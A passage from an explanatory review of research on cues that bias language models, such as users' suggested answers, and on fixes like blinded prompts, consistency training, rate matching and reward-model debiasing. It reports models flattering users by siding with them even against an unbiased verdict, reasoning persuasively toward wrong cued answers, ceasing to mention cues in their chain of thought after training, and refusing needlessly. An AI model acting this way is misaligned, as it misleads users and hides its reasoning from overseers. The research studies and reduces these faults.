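In this remedy, the copy really lacks the information, so the model doesn't have to imagine not knowing it. The original model doesn't have to reason well either, since it can repeat the copy's answer. A program could keep the cue from affecting the answer just as well by sending only the edited prompt and returning the reply. Christian and Mazor mention a similar option, in which the model edits the conversation and continues from the edited version.

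### When models override the blinded answer

The second experiment used 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to wash the dishes. Each prompt contained both sides' accounts in full, labelled "My side" and "Their side". The researchers swapped the labels and the order of the accounts, so a model that based its decision on the facts would support the same person whichever side the user took.

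Relabelling a side as the user's own raised support for that side by an average of 16.10 logits in Qwen and 9.34 in GPT-4.1. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 favoured the other party in a minority of them. Instructions left Qwen's average preference for the user above 11 logits. In GPT-4.1, most instructions reduced it to between 2.5 and 6.6, but telling the model not to be sycophantic produced an average preference of 5.94 logits for the other party. GPT-4.1 had overcorrected, so its answer still depended on which side was the user's.

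For the blinded version, Christian and Mazor replaced the two labels with random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". When they gave the models the copy's verdict, the preference for the user became much smaller but remained significant. GPT-4.1 followed the copy in 83% of cases when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it did not. The published figures for Qwen are 94% and 89%, with 85% overall, which cannot all be right because the overall rate must lie between the other two. The gap between favourable and unfavourable verdicts was significant in most conditions for both models.

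Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", since they sided with the user after reading an unbiased verdict. A simpler possible explanation is that the label "My side", which was still in the context, kept adding to the log-odds of the user's side. The models would then follow the copy's verdict in most cases, but less often when it went against the user. That would produce the same gap without any intention. Similarly, the user's opinion kept affecting answers when Weston and Sukhbaatar left the original prompt in the context.

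Whatever causes the disagreement, the tool lets a user read the prompt sent to the copy, the copy's reply and the final answer, and so see when the model departed from its blinded answer. This record is more dependable than a chain of thought, which may omit the cue. It does not show which answer is right, since a model might override its copy for a good reason.

### Knowing what to hide

Hiding a cue works only if someone knows what the cue is, and in these experiments the researchers knew because they had added it themselves. The models' own attempts to write a blinded prompt show that part of a cue can easily remain in the prompt, even when the instruction names it. Pronouns are among the easier traces to remove, but a person's first name, school or hobbies can also suggest race or gender, and some of these details may be relevant to the decision.

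Christian and Mazor note that fairness sometimes requires knowing a fact instead of hiding it. Accuracy also requires knowing a cue when it is good evidence, such as a specialist's guess, because a hidden cue gets no weight.

Hiding the cue may not be possible when the problem is a default answer. When a user asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, the short distance makes the model more likely to recommend walking, but the model would need that distance to advise someone who only wants to buy a gift card there. To decide that the distance should be removed, someone must already have noticed that the car has to make the trip, which answers the question.

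## Training models to answer as if the cue were absent

Hiding a cue requires finding and removing it in every new prompt. Consistency training aims to make this unnecessary by teaching the model to respond to a prompt with a cue as it would without the cue. Fine-tuning on SynAnchors was a small attempt to reduce anchoring, but most work on consistency training concerns suggested answers.

### Learning from blinded answers

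Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a method known as BCT, which has three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question without a cue, and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Pick one of the options at random and add a cue that favours it, such as a remark from the user.
3. Train the model to produce the saved reasoning and answer when it gets the prompt with the cue.

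BCT trains a model to resist the cue, and it doesn't require correct answers because the training target is whatever the model wrote in the first step. If the model wrote that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the target is still Sydney when the user suggests Melbourne, even though the correct answer is Canberra.

The cue has to favour a random option because a cue that was always wrong would carry information. Suppose there are four options and the cue never favours the target. A model with no idea of the answer could rule out the cued option and raise its chance of matching the target from 1/4 to 1/3. It would learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, so the cue would still affect its answers. A random cue favours the target a quarter of the time, so neither following it nor avoiding it helps.

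Chua and colleagues applied BCT to GPT-3.5 Turbo with 10,000 training pairs, half with reasoning and half with direct answers. The cue was always a suggested answer, but they varied its wording and its place in the prompt. They mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities. They also trained a control model on its own answers to prompts without cues, because further training can change a model's behaviour even if no cue is involved.

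### The biased reasoning rate

To measure the effect of a cue, Chua and colleagues point it at a wrong option and calculate

biased reasoning rate = P(that option | prompt with the cue) − P(that option | prompt without it)

Subtracting the second term removes the cases in which the model would have made the same mistake without the cue. If a model picks the option 38% of the time with the cue and 15% without it, its rate is 23%.

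For suggested answers, GPT-3.5's rate fell from 23% to 3% after BCT, on question sets that were not in the training data. The control model's rate was 16%, so about a third of the improvement came from further training alone. The table also shows eight cues that were absent from training.

| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
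| A wrong answer in the model's own earlier reply | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| An example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| An argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| A black square that marked the right option in the examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Examples in which a bet's outcome matched its wisdom | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| An irrelevant fact about an option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| The order of two responses | 51% | 48% | 49% |
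| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

For "Are you sure?" and the order of responses, the figures are the share of answers that changed. BCT beat the control on every cue except order. Training with a single version of the suggestion reduced the average rate on untrained cues by only about 20%, compared with 37% when the wording varied.

BCT also reduced the number of persuasive wrong answers. The researchers read 971 replies to MMLU questions and looked for reasoning that followed a cue to a wrong answer without contradicting itself. They found it in 27.2% of GPT-3.5's replies before BCT and 15.1% after. A reader who does not know the subject would have trouble spotting these errors.

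### Why order hardly improved

BCT left 95% of GPT-3.5's order effect in place, about the same as the control. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the model had no cue text to learn to ignore. BCT also can't target order directly, because it needs the model's answer to a prompt without the cue, and a list always has an order. Set-LLM avoids this problem by changing how the model processes the list.

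Default answers pose a similar difficulty, because the model's answer to the original question is the mistake itself.

BCT also did not make the model more consistent in general. Chua and colleagues wrote ten versions of each question in a set and measured how much the model's answers varied. The entropy of the answers was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after it, for both BCT and the control. The model had learned to ignore certain kinds of added text, but its answers still depended on how the question was worded.

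These results come from an old model. Later researchers have applied the method to newer ones and changed what the model has to match.

### Matching activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared the model's activations instead of its words. They first tried activation patching: they ran Gemma 2 2B on questions without a cue, then copied its activations into runs in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Copying them at every layer and every position in the prompt raised the share of suggestions the model avoided from 49% to 86%, while copying them at a single layer raised it to only 65%.

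A score of 86% is close to the highest we would expect. Gemma 2 2B got 39% of the plain questions wrong. If it spread these errors evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick the user's option 13% of the time by chance and avoid it 87% of the time. Patching therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the cue's effect.

Patching requires a clean copy of every prompt, so Irpan and colleagues trained models to produce the clean activations themselves. They call this activation consistency training (ACT). It minimises

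loss = average over l and t of ‖h(l, t) − h₀(l, t)‖²

Here h(l, t) is the activation at layer l and token t when the model being trained reads the prompt with the cue, and h₀(l, t) is the original model's activation on the clean prompt. The double bars and the square give the squared distance between them. The loss is 0 when the two activations match at every layer and token compared.

ACT compares only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. The cue's words have no counterpart in the clean prompt, and training was less stable when the researchers included every position. If the cue comes first, the shared ending contains the whole question and its options. The activations there differ mainly because attention heads carry information forward from the cue, the influence ACT is meant to remove. If the cue comes last, the shared ending may contain only the marker that closes the prompt,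 leaving ACT far fewer activations to compare.

### Fresh answers, old answers and preferences

Irpan and colleagues compared ACT and BCT with two other kinds of training. One trained the model on old answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for Chua and colleagues. The other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trained it to favour its answer to the clean prompt over its answer to the prompt with the cue. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of wrong suggestions the model avoided, and the second is its accuracy on plain MMLU questions.

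| Model | Before training | Old answers | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
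| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

ACT and BCT performed about equally well, and both beat DPO on every model except the smallest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking turned off, had less to gain because it already avoided most wrong suggestions. BCT improved its score by 3.2 points, ACT made no clear difference, and DPO made it follow wrong suggestions more often.

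On Gemma 2 2B, even the successful methods, ACT and BCT, reached only 64.0% and 61.7%, well short of the 86% for patching. Much of the cue's influence therefore remained after training.

The old answers hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash the most, lowering its accuracy on plain questions by 24 points. Training on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, probably gave Gemini some of that model's weaknesses. The age gap between the two models seems to matter. In a separate experiment on refusals, the old answers came from the previous generation of Gemma or Gemini, and MMLU accuracy was only 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than after BCT with fresh answers. ACT and BCT also both made models comply with fewer disguised harmful requests. BCT had the larger effect but caused more needless refusals.

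### Training on the model's current replies

BCT saves its target answers before training begins, and a model may learn to reproduce their wording without becoming much more resistant. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead let the model write a new reply to the prompt with the cue at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which gets the prompt without the cue, then scores each token of the reply:

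δ = log P(token | prompt with the cue) − log P₀(token | prompt without it)

P is the probability from the model in training, and P₀ is the probability from the frozen copy. If the model gives a token in the reply a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives it 0.2, δ is log(0.6/0.2) = log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes that token less likely. Training corrects the reasoning the model currently produces, not text it may no longer write.

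On three newer models, including Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, the new method cut the average share of replies that gave the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while a version of BCT cut it to 11.2%. Accuracy on prompts without a suggestion hardly changed. But BCT lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general tests by 15 to 35 points, while the new method kept them within about 7 points of the original. The test prompts had the same format as the training prompts, so the experiment does not show how well the improvement carries over to other cues.

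Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that BCT also trains models not to mention cues. The model writes the saved replies without seeing the cue, so the replies never mention it. On questions where a cue still changed the answer, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b mentioned it much less often after BCT, while control training left the rate about the same. BCT would therefore make it harder to detect a cue's influence by reading the chain of thought.

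Their alternative, rate matching, considers only the final answer. The model answers each question many times with the cue and many times without it. Each reply to the prompt with the cue then earns

reward = −(p − p₀) × (T − p)

Here p is the share of replies that give the cued option when the cue is present, and p₀ is the share when it is absent. T is 1 if the reply gives the cued option and 0 otherwise. If p is 40% and p₀ is 5%, a reply that gives the cued option gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other reply gets 0.14. When p and p₀ are equal, every reward is zero. Mentioning the cue does not lower the reward.

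Imran and colleagues trained Llama and gpt-oss-20b to resist arguments for a wrong option. BCT reduced the effect of these arguments more than rate matching did. On five untrained cues, the two methods helped Llama equally, but only rate matching helped gpt-oss-20b on average. Rate matching made gpt-oss-20b mention the trained cue less often but did not significantly reduce mentions of any untrained cue. Rate matching needed 256 sampled replies per question, but only 64 questions, compared with at least 2,000 for BCT.

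Imran and colleagues counted some chance changes in the models' answers as effects of the cue, which weakens the evidence. Their test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set so hard that the untrained models were right only 11% to 13% of the time, and models often change their answers to such questions by chance.

Rate matching could help with order effects because it doesn't need a clean prompt. The target can be the average rate across several versions of a prompt, such as versions that list the options in different orders. Imran and colleagues didn't test order effects, so this remains a proposal.

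### What changes inside the model

ACT and BCT seem to work differently inside a model. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, its activations on the two prompts moved further apart. Training with ACT hardly reduced the loss that BCT minimises. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compares ACT with two other methods that act on internal values. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, all three shifted the activations in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.79 (1 means identical directions).

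Different training methods can act on the same mechanism. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four methods on the same data: BCT, ACT, rate matching and a method that matches attention patterns. They already knew of a few attention heads that carry cues to the answer in the original models. After training, they replaced these heads' activations with those from the clean prompt, which corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused. Doing the same with random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training had weakened the cues' influence through these heads but had not removed the pathway.

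The location of the cue also made a large difference. Every training cue came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved the suggestion to the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of its effect, and BCT made Llama follow it more often than before. Training with BCT on cues in four places made it work at the end of the prompt too, but halved its benefit for Llama when the cue came first. A test that keeps the cue in its training position would not reveal the failure at other positions.

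### Rewarding correct answers under balanced cues

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning with an answer key, whereas consistency training never checks whether an answer is right. They gave Qwen3-4B two-option questions and added a claim about majority opinion, such as that 90% of people choose a certain option. The claim was right half the time, which is chance with two options, so it carried no information about the answer.

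A correct answer earns 1 point. If the claim is wrong, a correct answer earns a bonus of g and following the claim receives a penalty of g. If the claim is right, a wrong answer receives a penalty of h, and agreeing with the claim earns no bonus. A reply in the required format also earns a small reward.

Wang and colleagues argue that ignoring the claim is the best strategy under these rewards, but this is not quite true for a model that is unsure of the answer, unless h is twice g. Suppose both are 0.5 and the model considers the two options equally likely. Choosing the claimed option earns 1 or −0.5, an average of 0.25. Choosing the other earns 1.5 or −0.5, an average of 0.5, so the rewards would favour going against the majority.

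The table shows accuracy on 432 questions from subjects that were absent from training. The last two cues were also absent from training.

| Cue | Training | Cue is right | No cue | Cue is wrong | Answers a wrong cue left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | Before | 83.8% | 77.0% | 70.1% | 63.6% |
| Majority opinion | After | 91.9% | 84.4% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Expert's opinion | Before | 82.5% | 77.0% | 73.1% | 68.5% |
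| Expert's opinion | After | 87.9% | 84.4% | 75.6% | 72.9% |
| Irrelevant information | Before | 78.8% | 77.0% | 45.9% | 40.6% |
| Irrelevant information | After | 77.5% | 84.4% | 85.0% | 79.7% |

When the cue was majority opinion, training made the model more accurate in general and cut the accuracy it lost to a wrong claim from 6.9 points to 1.1. When the cue was an expert's opinion, accuracy under a wrong cue also rose, but only because the model had become better at the questions. The loss caused by the cue grew from 3.9 to 8.8 points. Accuracy under a wrong cue is therefore not enough to tell whether a model has become more resistant.

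The gain on irrelevant information looks very large but is doubtful. The untrained model's four published scores for this cue are almost the same on the test questions as on the validation questions, which suggests a copying error.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the reasoning behind Chua and colleagues' random cues. Training only on wrong claims raised the share of answers that a wrong claim left unchanged to 84.2%, but lowered the share that a right claim left unchanged from 90.4% to 71.2%. The model had learned to distrust majority opinion, even when it was right.

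The balanced training did not reduce the order effect either. Qwen3-4B was 45.5 points more accurate when the correct option came first than when it came second, and training widened the gap to 49.5 points.

Wang and colleagues also read 50 samples of reasoning from each training method. After training on written examples, 89% of the samples included a statement that the model was thinking independently, but only 12% used relevant knowledge. After reinforcement learning, 72% included such a statement and 87% used relevant knowledge. These statements are therefore poor evidence that a model reasoned about the question.

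### Position bias in reward models

Open-ended requests usually have no answer key, so developers often train a reward model to predict which replies people would prefer, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. If the reward model gives higher scores to replies that follow a cue, this training can teach the language model to follow it.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models and found position bias in all of them. The preference for an answer varied with its position in the list by 2% to 28%, depending on the model. An older model strongly favoured the last option, while newer ones each favoured at least one position.

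They tried to remove the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's activations over examples with a certain feature and over examples without it, then took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction p. They removed the part of each activation h that lies along p:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (0, 1), then h′ is (3, 0). The reward model computes the score from h′, so a difference along p alone can no longer change the score.

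This significantly reduced position bias in three of the five reward models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues did not train language models with the corrected scores, so we don't know how much of the improvement would carry over to a language model trained on them.

Agreement with users was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues tested only questions that a reward model got right without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models still preferred agreement in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a single direction could not reduce this preference without other losses, such as less support for users who were right.

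### Preserving a model's mistakes

The most direct objection to consistency training is that a model's answer to the clean prompt may be wrong. In 239 of the questions in Gupta and colleagues' training data, the user happened to suggest the right answer. In 144 of those, Gemma's own answer was different, and therefore wrong, and BCT trained it to keep that answer. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge the risk and, for refusals, used only prompts that the model had handled safely without the added text.

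On ordinary questions, this training seems to preserve the model's existing mistakes without adding many new ones. After bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), GPT-3.5's accuracy without a cue fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, compared with 61.1% for the control model. Gupta and colleagues found losses of at most 5 points on their test questions.

The risk is greater when a model's ordinary behaviour is already faulty. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first made models sycophantic by training them to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, which led them to confirm wrong answers too. Further training with BCT raised the rate at which the models confirmed wrong answers by an average of 10.0 percentage points, and ACT raised it by 18.8. BCT's results varied too much to rule out chance, but ACT lowered the rate in only 2 of 20 runs.

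Africa and Mani explain that these models' replies to clean prompts were often already sycophantic. Many of the sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of praise and confirmation, which consistency training could reinforce. Irpan and colleagues started from ordinary assistants whose clean answers were usually not sycophantic, so the two results do not conflict. Africa and Mani also found that the starting model mattered, since consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in Llama 3.1 base models but hardly changed it in the instruction-tuned versions.

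### Ignoring useful suggestions

A model that learns to ignore suggestions may also ignore good ones. Chua and colleagues saw a hint of this after BCT, when accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks where the user wants a mistake repeated exactly. Their tests of resistance, like those of Irpan and colleagues, used only wrong suggestions, so a model could score well on them by ignoring everything the user suggests.

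Gupta and colleagues tested right and wrong suggestions on the same questions, all of which the models got wrong without a suggestion. Before training, the models followed both kinds more than half the time. After training, both rates were far lower and had fallen by nearly the same amount. Across the four methods, the drop for right suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

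Training only on correct answers did not solve the problem. In one version of BCT, Gupta and colleagues used the model's answer as the target if it was right, used the user's suggestion if that was right, and dropped questions where neither was. The model then followed more right suggestions than after ordinary BCT, but also more wrong ones. These experiments used small models that answered without reasoning, so the models had little chance to check a suggestion. But Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Tang and Khanna in which two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters also agreed less with correct users after similar training.

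Whether ignoring a user's suggestion is a fault depends on how often the suggestion is right. In Gupta and colleagues' training data, the user was right about 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing among four or five options. Ignoring such a user is sensible, even though it means losing some correct answers. A model could do better only by checking each suggestion, since recognising a right answer can be easier than finding one. Ignoring a specialist who is right 90% of the time would be a mistake.

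Wang and colleagues' results on majority opinion are more encouraging, because a correct claim still raised accuracy by 7.5 points after training, about as much as before. They also report that their model did not reject legitimate authority in a separate test, though they consider excessive scepticism still a risk. On their validation questions, however, a correct claim lowered accuracy by 2.5 points after training, and an incorrect one lowered it by 12.1 points.

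Jhang's anchoring test would suit this problem, because a well-trained model should ignore the random number but still give some weight to the number from a "reliable" source. Wang and colleagues say they did not test anchoring, and the other consistency-training experiments did not use numerical anchors either.
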